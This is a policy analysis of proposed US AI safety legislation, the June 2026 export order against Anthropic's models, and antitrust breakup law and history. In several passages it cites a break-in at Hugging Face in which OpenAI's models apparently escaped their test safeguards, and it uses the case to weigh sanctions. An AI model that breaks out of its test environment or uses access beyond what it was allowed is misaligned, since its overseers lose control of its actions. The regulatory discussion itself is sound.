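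The court would decide without deferring to the department or to outside evaluators. According to a critic quoted in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), it would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public, but the draft doesn't tell it to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Evaluators could certify themselves. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws and suggested that later proposals would address some other criticisms.

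The word "imminent" is the biggest problem. Test results can show that a model could help someone make a weapon, but they rarely show that anyone is about to use it that way. By the time the department could prove that, an attacker might already have what they needed. Requiring a court's approval is easier to defend, because a judge is a check on an official who acts without good evidence.

The newest bills are stronger. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representative Don Beyer and two colleagues, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a revised version of the FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act goes furthest. It would require a developer to show that an advanced model is safe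 and get approval before releasing it, whereas Anthropic's draft would require the government to show that a model is dangerous.

### The Sanders and Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose the heaviest penalties in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which is separate from the Sanders draft that would split AI businesses from all others. The bill would ban AI systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had set safety rules. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment, and gives the bill long odds.

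Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk, a government technology news site, describes this as cancelling a company's charter and permanently dissolving it. Sanders's office did not explain how this would work or whether anyone would liquidate the company's assets, according to The Daily Wire.

Those details matter because a developer's most valuable asset may be the dangerous model. In an ordinary liquidation, an administrator sells assets to the highest bidder, who could be a less careful rival. The bill provides for the agency to supervise the destruction of a superintelligent system, but a company that broke the pause with a less advanced model would still leave behind its model weights, research and data centres, and its staff would probably go to competitors. Any law that allows dissolution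 should specify who guards the models from the first day and who decides whether to sell or destroy them.

### The National AI Charter Act framework

Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposal would combine safety rules and structural rules in one licence. She released the National AI Charter Act framework on 1 October 2026 but has not yet introduced it as a bill. Every AI company would need a federal charter to do business in the United States (Swenson, 2026, *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI*). A company that refused the terms, broke them or endangered the public would have to shut down.

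Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) sets out the main terms:

- **Licensing.** Congress itself would approve the charter of any AI company worth $1 billion or more. A new National AI Charter Authority would approve the smaller ones. Charters would need renewal every 10 years.
- **Testing.** A company would have to show that a high-risk system was safe in an isolated government facility, and get federal approval before releasing it.
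- **Shutdown.** Companies would have to maintain an emergency shutdown system that federal safety inspectors could trigger by direct order.
- **Management.** Executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. Boards would include a safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate.
- **Separation.** A company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. AI companies could not run search engines or social media, or own businesses in sectors such as retail and banking. They could not hold stakes in each other or share directors.

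Rep. Jayapal, whose district includes Amazon's headquarters, told an interviewer that Amazon would have to choose between its cloud infrastructure and its AI systems (Saxena, 2026, *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*). Under her proposed framework, Google would probably have to separate Gemini from both its search engine and its cloud, and Microsoft would probably have to sell its stake in OpenAI. The framework doesn't define "AI company", so it isn't yet clear whether a bank that trains its own fraud-detection model would need a charter.

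Jayapal argues in The Capitol Forum's *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026) that AI's risks all arise from market structure, surveillance and the profit motive. This argument is more convincing for some risks than others. A company that earns money from its users' attention has a motive to build a chatbot that encourages dependence, but the break-in at Hugging Face had no obvious link to what OpenAI owns. Testing and shutdown powers would help with dangers like the break-in even if Congress rejected the separation rules.

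The weakest part of the framework is the role it gives Congress. National banks get their charters from an agency, the Comptroller's office, which can apply the same criteria to each applicant. A vote in Congress could instead depend on lobbying, on where a company builds its data centres, or on which party its founders support. Congress chartered the Second Bank of the United States and voted in 1832 to renew its charter, but President Andrew Jackson vetoed the renewal after a long political fight, and the charter expired in 1836.

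| Proposal | Who could stop a model | When | Heaviest sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate negotiators' draft | The government, subject to a court challenge | It judges an advanced model unsafe | Block on release |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | The risk is severe, foreseeable and imminent | Block on release or use |
| MONITOR Act | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | The model lacks the required approval | At least refusal of a licence |
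| Sanders and Casar | A new federal agency | The system is superintelligent or lacks approval | Dissolution, and prison for individuals |
| Jayapal's framework | Federal officials, including safety inspectors | The system fails testing or endangers the public | Shutdown of the company |

### Incumbents and slow agencies

Licences can protect the companies that already have them. A large developer can spread the cost of testing and lawyers over billions of dollars in revenue, while a new one has to pay before it earns anything. Jayapal's $1 billion threshold would make this worse, because investors often value AI start-ups above that amount long before the start-ups sell a product. Such a start-up would need an act of Congress to begin work and, unlike OpenAI, might not have experienced lobbyists to help it get one.

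Banking offers mixed evidence about how serious this effect is. Americans founded hardly any new banks in the years after 2010, but Federal Reserve economists attributed most of the decline in new banks to low interest rates and a weak economy. Small filers also gained less from living wills than large ones did, and companies with less than $100 billion in non-bank assets told GAO they had seen few benefits. An AI regulator could limit the problem by requiring approval only for models with dangerous capabilities and by paying for testing at companies with little revenue.

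Agencies may also be too slow or have too few experts to judge a model in time. If the law requires approval before release, every delay costs the developer money and keeps a useful product from its customers. An overworked agency may let a dangerous model through if the law allows release unless the regulator objects. A reasonable compromise is a fixed deadline that the agency can extend once, in writing, by naming the test it still needs to run.

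### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

A government that can block a model can also use that power to punish a company it dislikes. In June 2026, the Commerce Department showed how quickly it could stop a leading developer's models, using export controls rather than an AI safety law.

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic publicly launched its Fable 5 model, the department sent the company a letter about Fable and the more powerful Mythos. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence to export the models or give foreign nationals, including its own employees, access to them. The order did not restrict Americans' access, but Anthropic shut off both models for all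 customers to be sure of complying.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that the government's reason was the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) carries a Reuters report based on a copy of the letter. The concern is plausible for a model with strong hacking abilities.

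The government's handling of the order is more troubling. Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* relays an Axios account in which a source said that Anthropic had already completed the government's pre-release testing and received approval to deploy Fable, and that officials first cited a national security threat without giving details. The official in charge of export controls later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). The order also came after the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in March, as Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026) notes.

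On 26 June Lutnick allowed a limited return of Anthropic's Mythos. He wrote in his letter that the company had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" but did not elaborate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He later withdrew the controls completely, Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports.

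None of this proves a political motive, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that the government had not published the order, so outsiders had little way to tell a real emergency from a punishment. Both supporters and opponents of AI regulation criticized the order, according to Reuters' *US order cutting access to Anthropic’s AI models sparks criticism* (2026). The order also helps explain Anthropic's draft bill, which Hashim describes as the work of a company trying to protect itself from "a capricious executive branch".

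A law could allow fast action without giving one official so much discretion. The regulator could block a model immediately, but the order would expire after 14 days unless a judge extended it. Federal courts put the same limit on restraining orders they issue before hearing the other side. The regulator would have to publish its reasons, apart from details that would help an attacker, and apply the same test to every company's models. It would also have to disclose anything the company promised in return for lifting the order. These rules would give the company and the public grounds to challenge the order in court, though they would not stop a determined president.

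### A ladder of sanctions

The bank rules and the AI proposals together suggest a series of increasingly severe sanctions. Officials would need stronger evidence for the more severe ones, where mistakes do more damage and are harder to reverse. US regulators would need new laws to impose several of these sanctions.

| Rung | Sanction | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Notice of a deficiency, with a deadline | A specific gap in the plan that two reviewers found separately |
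| 2 | Fine, set as a share of revenue | Dated documents that prove a missed deadline, a false statement or a broken commitment |
| 3 | Compulsory safeguards and an outside monitor | A test or incident in which the company's own safeguards failed |
| 4 | Limits on growth, such as larger training runs or acquisitions | A revised plan that still fails, and an auditor's finding that growth would add to the danger |
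| 5 | Temporary block on a model | Evidence that this model could cause severe harm and that its safeguards would probably not prevent it |
| 6 | Suspension of the company's licence | Repeated or deliberate violations after earlier sanctions |
| 7 | Divestiture or separation | Proof that ownership causes the failures, that lesser sanctions have not worked, and that the separated businesses would be safer |
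| 8 | Dissolution | Proof that new owners or managers could not make the company safe, and a plan to secure or destroy its models |

An official should be able to go straight to the fifth rung in an emergency, because a company can cause severe harm before it has missed a deadline. The block should also apply to use inside the company if the danger starts there. Before using any other rung, the official should normally try the lower ones. The official should state in each order what the company must do to have it lifted.

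The break-in at Hugging Face would have justified the third rung, because OpenAI's safeguards had clearly failed. A regulator could have required better isolation for such tests and sent in a monitor. It could also have blocked the models temporarily if they were likely to do it again. A growth limit would have made sense only if OpenAI's corrections then failed.

The incident does not support divestiture. That would change if internal documents showed that an investor had repeatedly pushed a developer to skip safety tests and kept doing so after fines and growth limits. Even then, an American official would need a legal basis for ordering a sale, which without a new law would probably mean bringing an antitrust case.

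## Legal grounds for a breakup and how courts have ruled

No competition law forbids a company to be large or requires it to have a good risk plan, so a developer could lead its market and publish a hopeless plan without giving officials grounds to break it up. If it lied about the plan, the FTC could act against the deception, but that usually results in an order to stop. Officials who want a breakup have to prove something else, and the legal tests differ between the United States, the EU, Britain and Germany.

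### Monopolisation under US law

Section 2 of the Sherman Act makes it illegal to monopolise a market. The government must prove that a company has monopoly power and that it gained or kept that power by shutting out rivals. The Supreme Court has held since 1966 that growth through "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident" is lawful.

Courts have seldom found monopoly power in a company with less than half of its market. Nvidia probably has at least that share. Anthropic and OpenAI together have 67 per cent of API revenue, so at most one of them could have half or more.

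A judge needs stronger proof to break up a company than to order it to stop illegal conduct. A judge can find a violation if the conduct "reasonably appears capable of making a significant contribution" to the monopoly. The federal appeals court in Washington requires "a clearer indication of a significant causal connection" between the conduct and the company's power before a judge can order a breakup.

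Suppose Nvidia delayed deliveries to any customer that also bought chips from AMD. A court could ban the delays if they seemed capable of helping Nvidia stay dominant. Before splitting up the company, the court would want to know how much of Nvidia's dominance came from the delays and how much from having better chips and software.

### Merger law

Section 7 of the Clayton Act bans purchases of companies or shares that "may" substantially lessen competition, so the government has to show only that harm is likely. Companies must report large deals in advance, and the antitrust agencies can ask a court to block them.

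The agencies can also challenge a deal long after it closes. The chemical company DuPont bought 23 per cent of General Motors between 1917 and 1919. The government sued in 1949, and in 1961 the Supreme Court ordered DuPont to give up all the shares. The Court considered divestiture the natural remedy for an illegal purchase, so once the government has proved a violation, it can obtain a breakup more easily than under section 2.

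Merger law could apply to Microsoft's stake in OpenAI, Google's stake in Anthropic or SpaceX's purchase of Cursor. It is little use against a business that a company built itself, such as Google's TPU chip business.

### European powers

Under Article 102 of the EU treaty, a company may be dominant but may not abuse its dominance. The European Commission can fine a company that does up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover and order it to change its conduct. The Commission can order a sale only if no behavioural remedy would be equally effective, or if any equally effective one would burden the company more than the sale would. According to the preamble to the regulation that sets out these powers, changing a company structure that existed before the abuse is proportionate only if that structure creates a substantial risk of lasting or repeated violations.

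In practice the Commission has relied on fines and conduct orders. In July 2026 the EU's top court confirmed a €4.1 billion fine on Google for its Android licensing, according to Law360's *EU Top Court Upholds €4.1B Google Android Fine*, but Google kept Android.

The EU's Digital Markets Act offers another route to a breakup. It sets fixed duties for "gatekeepers", large platforms that businesses depend on to reach customers. If the Commission finds a gatekeeper in breach three times within eight years, and the gatekeeper has kept or strengthened its position, the Commission can investigate and order it to sell part of its business. It can also temporarily ban the company from buying other digital businesses. The Act covers search engines, virtual assistants and cloud computing, but doesn't list AI models separately. Any sale must be proportionate to the breaches, so repeated violations involving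 an app store would be weak grounds for making a company sell its AI laboratory.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can order a sale without finding that anyone broke the law. After an investigation, it has to show that some feature of a market harms competition and that the remedy is reasonable and practicable. Its predecessor used this power in 2009 to make the airport operator BAA sell Gatwick and Stansted. A CMA inquiry into cloud computing concluded in July 2025 that competition was not working well. It did not order a sale, but recommended that the CMA consider special conduct rules for AWS and Microsoft.

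Germany has had a similar power since November 2023. Its Federal Cartel Office must first study a sector and find a significant and continuing disruption of competition. It can order a company to sell a business only as a last resort, and only if the company is dominant or the office has designated it as having paramount importance across markets. The company does not have to sell for less than half of an independent auditor's valuation.

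The British power suits the model layer better than section 2 does, because it can deal with several strong companies even when none is a monopolist. But both countries' powers exist to protect competition, so neither would let an official split a developer because its models were dangerous.

### What the US government asked for and what it got

| Case | Breakup the government wanted | Final result |
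|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2000–2004 | Separate companies for Windows and for applications | A trial judge ordered the split, an appeals court cancelled it, and conduct rules replaced it |
| Google search, September 2025 | Sale of the Chrome browser, and possibly of Android later | No sale; limits on contracts, and data for rivals |
| Meta, November 2025 | Sale of Instagram and WhatsApp | The government lost the case |
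| Google advertising technology, September 2026 | Sale of an advertising exchange, and possibly of more later | No sale; equal access for rivals |

The Google search case is still on appeal, and the FTC has appealed in the Meta case. According to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, all three breakup attempts since Microsoft have failed, with trials against Amazon and Apple still to come.

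### Microsoft and the causation requirement

In the 1990s Microsoft made it hard for computer users to get the Netscape browser and Java, a programming technology. Both could run software on any operating system, which might have made Windows less necessary. A trial judge found that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly and in June 2000 ordered the company to split in two.

In 2001, the appeals court upheld much of the finding against Microsoft but cancelled the split. It did so because the judge had neither heard evidence about the remedy nor properly explained how it would restore competition. The court also removed him from the case for discussing it with reporters. It told his successor that divestiture might be inappropriate unless Microsoft's conduct had caused its market position. The Justice Department then dropped its request for a breakup.

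The appeals court recognised that this requirement can be hard to meet, because a monopolist that crushes a rival early leaves little evidence of what the rival might have become. The government could therefore win the case without proving that Netscape would otherwise have succeeded, but the court still wanted stronger evidence of causation before a breakup.

Google later argued that this stronger evidence had to show it would have lost its monopoly without the illegal conduct. Judge Amit Mehta rejected that reading in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), because nobody can reconstruct how a technology market would have developed over ten years without that conduct. The government therefore needs more than a reasonable inference but less than certainty. How much more is unclear, because no court has ordered a breakup under the Microsoft test.

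### Google search and the arrival of chatbots

Judge Mehta ruled in 2024 that Google illegally kept its monopolies in general search and in the text ads shown with search results by paying browser makers, phone makers and mobile networks to make it their exclusive default. The Justice Department and a group of states then asked the court to make Google sell Chrome, and to make it sell Android as well if competition had not increased substantially after five years.

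The argument for selling Chrome was that about a fifth of US searches went through the browser, where Google is the default. The government's economist estimated that a sale would move about 7 per cent of the market from Google to its rivals.

Mehta refused to order Google to sell Chrome, mainly because he could not attribute enough of Google's dominance to the illegal contracts. They had contributed significantly, but so had good search results and years of investment. He also thought a sale did not fit the violation. Google had built Chrome itself, and the illegal contracts concerned other companies' browsers and devices. Over 80 per cent of Chrome's users live outside the United States, while the case concerned only the US market.

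The engineering evidence also favoured Google. Chrome depends on other Google systems for signing in, storing data and detecting dangerous websites. A Google manager testified that a separated Chrome would be "a shadow of current Chrome", and Mehta doubted that a buyer could rebuild what Chrome would lose. Mehta rejected the request for a sale of Android more quickly. The government offered no evidence that a sale was feasible, and its own economist agreed that the idea "seemed to go too far".

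AI had more influence on the rest of the remedy. Mehta wanted to stop Google from using the same tactics to dominate chatbots, so he banned exclusive deals for the Gemini app as well as for search. He also rewrote the definition of a qualified competitor so that companies such as OpenAI could obtain some of Google's search data. Google must share parts of its search index and records of how people use its results with qualified competitors. It must also sell them search results while they build their own systems. The order lasts six years, and a technical committee helps enforce it.

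But AI was also one reason Mehta let Google keep paying for default placement. The government's economist thought a ban could move up to 31 per cent of searches to rivals, a figure Mehta found too speculative. He feared that losing the payments would hurt phone makers and might put the Firefox browser out of business. He also noted that AI companies were attracting hundreds of billions of dollars, and that an Apple executive had seen Google searches in Safari fall for the first time in 22 years. The AI companies seemed to him better able to challenge Google than any traditional search company except perhaps Microsoft. He promised to reconsider a ban if competition did not recover.

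An AI company could use the same reasoning to defend itself. OpenAI could point to Gemini and Claude, as Google pointed to ChatGPT, and argue that competition from new technology makes a breakup unnecessary.

The remedy has been hard to settle. Mehta's second *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), written when he turned his decision into a final judgment in December 2025, begins with the saying that "the devil is in the details". Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that ten months later, Google complained that the government wanted measures beyond what Mehta had intended.

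Both sides have appealed. Google wants the appeals court to throw out the whole case, arguing that "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The government wants the court to reverse the decision that lets Google keep paying to be the default search engine (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). The states argue that without a ban on these payments, Google can use the profits from its past violations to buy future defaults (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Both sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

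### Meta and the problem of time

The Meta case concerned Meta's purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. The FTC had allowed both deals. It sued in December 2020 under section 2, claiming that Meta had bought the two companies to protect a monopoly in "personal social networking", meaning services for keeping up with friends and family.

Judge James Boasberg ruled against the FTC in November 2025 without reaching the question of remedy. Because the agency wanted a forward-looking order, it had to prove that Meta was a monopolist at the time of the trial, whatever its position in 2012. By the time of the trial, people mostly used Facebook and Instagram to watch videos from strangers, much as they used TikTok and YouTube. When TikTok or Facebook became unavailable, many users switched to the other apps. Boasberg therefore put TikTok and YouTube in the same market as Meta's apps,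 which made Meta's share too small to be a monopoly.

The FTC wants the appeals court to reinstate the case (MediaPost, *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta*, 2026). Meta replies that friends' posts now make up less than 15 per cent of Facebook's feed and 5 per cent of Instagram's (MediaPost, *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges*, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports Meta and disputes how the FTC interprets the law that allows it to sue (Law360, *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law*).

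A case against an AI developer would face the same problem sooner. The FTC took almost five years to get a judgment, and the best AI models are overtaken within a few months. An official who sued over consumer chatbots today might have to prove in 2031 that chatbots were still a separate market.

### Google's advertising business

The advertising case was the government's best chance of a breakup. Google owns DFP, the main software that websites use to sell advertising space, and AdX, an exchange where advertisers bid for that space. Websites pay AdX about a fifth of what the advertisements earn. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had broken the law by monopolising both markets and tying the two products together.

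The government asked Judge Leonie Brinkema to make Google sell its ad exchange, AdX, within a year and publish the code that its ad server, DFP, uses to choose the winning advertisement. It also asked her to make Google sell the rest of DFP if those steps did not restore competition. She rejected all three requests on 2 September 2026, according to PPC Land's *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* (2026).

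Brinkema's reasons became public two weeks later. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies* (Montoya, 2026) explains that she thought a sale was too complex and believed that sharing data and connecting Google's products with rivals' would achieve the same result. She accepted Google's argument that courts do not order divestiture for illegal tying. She also criticised the government for not having secured a buyer, although interested companies had testified that they could not commit before examining the business. She was reluctant to disrupt the market further because she thought AI might threaten the growth of advertising on ordinary websites.

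The evidence on whether a breakup was feasible was more mixed than in the Chrome case. PPC Land reports that Google's internal documents showed it had studied shutting down AdX and publishing DFP's auction code, options close to what the government later requested. This makes it harder to believe that separation was impossible, though it does not prove that a sale would go smoothly.

Brinkema ordered Google to make DFP work as well with other exchanges as it does with AdX, and barred Google's main tool for buying advertisements from favouring its own exchange. A monitor and a technical committee will check compliance for six years, not the fifteen the government wanted. The Department of Justice (2026) called the relief substantial. It has left open an appeal over the breakup, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*.

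### The European Commission's view of the same business

The European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025 for favouring its own advertising services. Its preliminary view was that Google could end its conflicts of interest only by selling part of those services (Constantin, 2026, *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*). Google refused to sell and offered to change its products instead.

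The Commission and Brinkema disagree mainly about what Google's past behaviour proves. Montoya reports evidence that when Google dropped one unfair practice, it invented another. PPC Land says the Commission concluded from this that conduct rules would not be enough. Brinkema gave the evidence less weight because, in her view, a court does not break up a company just to be certain that it will have no motive to break the law again.

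The difference partly reflects the legal tests. Under EU law, the test is whether a company's structure creates a substantial risk of repeated violations, so a history of evasion is directly relevant. Under US law, it is how much of the company's power came from the illegal conduct.

The Commission may still settle for less than a sale. It tested Google's proposals with other companies in the industry, and Google has asked an EU court to annul the decision. Before this case, the Commission had never forced an unwilling company to sell a business because of an abuse. Brinkema's ruling doesn't bind the Commission, but Google can cite her remedies as an alternative to a sale. To order a sale, the Commission would have to explain why those remedies would not work equally well in Europe.

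### Blocking a deal before it closes

The Justice Department is examining Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, which Nvidia expects to complete in the first half of 2027, according to Stan (2026) in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*.

If the department wants to stop the deal, now is the easiest time. It has to prove only that the purchase may substantially lessen competition. Hugging Face still has its own managers, systems and contracts, so blocking the deal would not require engineers to separate the companies or a buyer for Hugging Face. Delay also hurts Nvidia more than the government. Nvidia abandoned its purchase of the chip designer Arm in 2022, about two months after the FTC sued to stop it.

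If Nvidia bought Hugging Face, five years later Hugging Face might run on Nvidia's internal systems, and its engineers might work on Nvidia's products. The government could still sue under merger law, but it would have to show which parts belonged to Hugging Face and how they could survive alone. The business might also be worth much less. Meta reportedly paid $400 million for Giphy, a library of animated images, in 2020. It sold Giphy for $53 million after the CMA ordered it to sell.

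Blocking the purchase would still be difficult. Nvidia and Hugging Face work mostly at different layers, so the deal would hardly change the HHI at either one, and the government could not rely on the presumption against mergers that raise it. It would have to prove that Nvidia could use Hugging Face against other chipmakers and would profit from doing so. Courts rejected similar arguments when the government tried to stop AT&T from buying Time Warner and Microsoft from buying the games company Activision.

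An official should therefore find out how easily developers could publish their models elsewhere, and whether Nvidia could make Hugging Face's software run worse on AMD or Google chips. If the department accepts Nvidia's promise to keep the platform open, it should put it in a court order, with a monitor and a right to reopen the case.

The review runs alongside a years-long investigation of Nvidia's wider conduct (Hess, 2026, *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition*). Officials want to know whether Nvidia offers more chips to customers who also buy its networking equipment and processors based on technology from the start-up Groq, according to a Chinese summary of Reuters' reporting (鲍, *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*). Doing this to keep out rivals might violate section 2, though the investigation is not evidence that Nvidia has done so.

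### Deals that escape review

An agency can't block a deal it has no power to review. In its $20 billion agreement with Groq, Nvidia licensed the start-up's technology and hired its top executives but did not buy the company. Stan reports that the Justice Department is examining whether Nvidia chose this structure to avoid a merger review.

Whether Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review an AI deal depends on the details of the deal. The CMA treated Microsoft's hiring of most of the staff of the AI start-up Inflection as a merger, then cleared it in 2024. In 2025 it decided that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control. It also found that it could not review Google's and Amazon's investments in Anthropic.

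A purchase can escape EU merger review if the target has too little revenue. Run:ai, an Israeli company that makes software for sharing AI chips between tasks, was below the EU threshold when Nvidia agreed to buy it in 2024. Italy used its own power to call in smaller deals and passed the case to the Commission, which approved the purchase that December. Nvidia nevertheless challenged the Commission's right to review it, and the EU's General Court is due to rule in December 2026.

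If Nvidia wins its case, the Commission could lose its main way of reviewing purchases of AI start-ups with little revenue. EU governments would then have to review such deals under national law or change the EU thresholds to consider a start-up's price as well as its revenue. Either way, the ruling will not decide whether Nvidia keeps Run:ai.

### Whether the courts are cautious or the law is weak

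Judges have arguably been right to be careful. They are not engineers, and a mistaken breakup could damage products that billions of people use. Google said its advertising exchange handles 55 million requests a second, according to ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026). Markets also changed. Meta's shifted while the FTC was suing, and chatbots became the first serious challenge to Google search in decades. Breaking up either company in 2020 might have fixed a problem that was already shrinking.

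The other reading is that the law requires too much before a court can order a breakup. The government proved two illegal monopolies in each of its Google cases, but Google kept all its businesses. Mehta acknowledged that Google's continued payments could preserve the conditions that had kept the search market from changing. In the advertising case, the Department of Justice (2025) cited a 1948 Supreme Court decision that treated divestiture as essential because a ban on future violations would not protect the public. In another brief, the department noted that the Court "routinely" approved divestitures in that era. But those cases mostly concerned monopolies built through illegal acquisitions, and Brinkema had declined to find that Google's advertising acquisitions were anticompetitive.

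Critics also point to the share price of Alphabet, Google's parent company, which rose 45 per cent in the year after the search ruling. This is weak evidence that the remedy failed, because investors were also buying shares in almost anything connected with AI.

Both readings are partly right, because the government lost for different reasons. In the Meta case, it could not prove a current monopoly, so a remedies rule more favourable to the government would not have helped. The Chrome request failed mainly on causation and on the fit between the remedy and the violation. In the advertising case, the government had proved that the two products were at the centre of the violation. A lack of evidence is therefore a weaker explanation for the court's refusal to order a breakup, and this case provides the strongest argument for changing the law.

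Congress could adopt the EU's test and let a judge order a sale when a company's structure makes further violations likely. It could also require a company that has broken section 2 to prove that a behavioural remedy will work, instead of requiring the government to prove that it will fail. Either change would have helped the government in the advertising case, but would not help it against an AI company that has broken no competition law.

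For such a company, Congress would need to give an agency a power like Britain's, or ban certain combinations of businesses outright, as Jayapal's charter proposal would. A British-style investigation would at least require evidence about the particular market. A ban would be quicker and avoid arguments about causation, but it could split companies whose combined businesses do no harm.

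## What past breakups achieved

Anyone deciding whether to break up a company has to predict the effects from few past cases. *The Failure of Structural Remedies in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases* (Crandall, 2001) reviewed 423 monopolisation cases that the US government won or settled between 1890 and 1996. Of these, 63 led to a divestiture or the dissolution of an organisation. Most of the 63 involved groups of companies that had fixed prices or shared out markets, and another 17 involved mergers. Only three involved a single company that had gained its power without conspiring or merging. A case against an AI developer that built its own models would fall into this last group.

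### Estimating what would have happened anyway

Prices, output and inventions change all the time, so a comparison of an industry before and after a breakup proves little. Most of the better studies add a comparison group that the breakup did not affect. The estimated effect is then

(T₁ − T₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

where T is the affected group, C is the comparison group, and 0 and 1 mean before and after. Suppose inventors file 100 telephone patents a year before a breakup and 150 after it, while patents in similar fields rise from 100 to 130. The estimate is 50 − 30 = 20 extra patents a year.

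This method assumes that both groups would have grown equally without the breakup. The estimate is wrong if something else changes only the affected group, or if the breakup also changes the comparison group. Suppose some engineers leave the similar fields to work on telephones, so that patents in those fields rise only to 120. The estimate goes up to 30, although the two groups together have gained just 10 from the breakup.

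The IBM case shows how easily a breakup could get credit for changes it didn't cause. The government sued IBM in 1969 for monopolising computers and dropped the case in 1982. By then, Crandall notes, IBM sold none of the products it had offered in 1969 and was struggling against Apple in personal computers. If a court had split IBM in 1975, many people would have credited the split with the rise of the personal computer.

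### Standard Oil, 1911

Standard Oil refined most of America's oil in the late nineteenth century and controlled pipelines that its rivals needed. In 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order to split it into separate companies, 34 by the usual count and 38 by Crandall's. Standard Oil's shareholders received shares in each new company, so the companies had the same owners at first. The ten refiners among them were also far apart and had little reason to compete with each other soon.

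Crandall doubts that the breakup of Standard Oil achieved much. Standard's share of refining capacity had already fallen from 82 per cent in 1899 to 64 per cent in 1911, because new companies such as Gulf Oil had grown up around the oilfields of Texas and Oklahoma. After allowing for economic growth, electricity production and the new oilfields, he found no significant change in crude oil prices after 1911, and output, if anything, fell slightly. Investors had not expected much either. Standard's shares lost only about 4 per cent relative to the market in the months after the Supreme Court's decision.

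However, his test is weak. It uses one figure a year, and only six of those years follow the breakup, four of them during the First World War. With so little data, the test could easily miss a real effect.

*The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) compared patents in oil-related fields with patents in neighbouring fields and found that oil-related patents rose by 14.9 per cent after the breakup (95 per cent confidence interval: 5.3 to 24.6 per cent).

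The main doubt about the patent study is how it chose the oil-related fields. Early records often lack company names and titles, so the study counted a field as oil-related if the word "oil" appeared in a patent title or owner's name between 1931 and 1940. This method may over-represent fields that grew because of the car. The two findings can both be right, since a breakup could encourage inventors without making crude oil cheaper within six years.

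### AT&T, 1984

AT&T's Bell System had more than 80 per cent of each of three American markets: local telephone service, long-distance calls and telephone equipment. Rivals in long-distance calls and equipment needed its local lines to reach customers, and the government accused it of refusing to connect them. Under a settlement reached in January 1982, AT&T gave up its local companies, which became seven regional ones on 1 January 1984. It kept its long-distance business, its equipment factories and most of its research arm, Bell Labs. The regional companies had to give every long-distance carrier equal access to their lines and could not make equipment.

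To estimate the breakup's effect on innovation, Watzinger and Schnitzer compared technical fields in which Bell had received at least five patents between 1965 and 1974 with closely related fields in which it had received fewer. Patenting in the two groups had followed similar trends through the 1970s. From 1982 to 1990, American inventors filed 19.0 per cent more patents a year in Bell's fields than would be expected from the comparison fields, with a confidence interval of 7.0 to 31.1 per cent. That is about 1,065 extra patents a year, or 2.6 per cent of all US patents granted to American inventors.

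Companies other than Bell produced the increase. About 63 per cent of it came from companies that already held patents, which means many of Bell's new competitors had the skills before the breakup gave them a market. Inventors also worked on a wider range of technologies.

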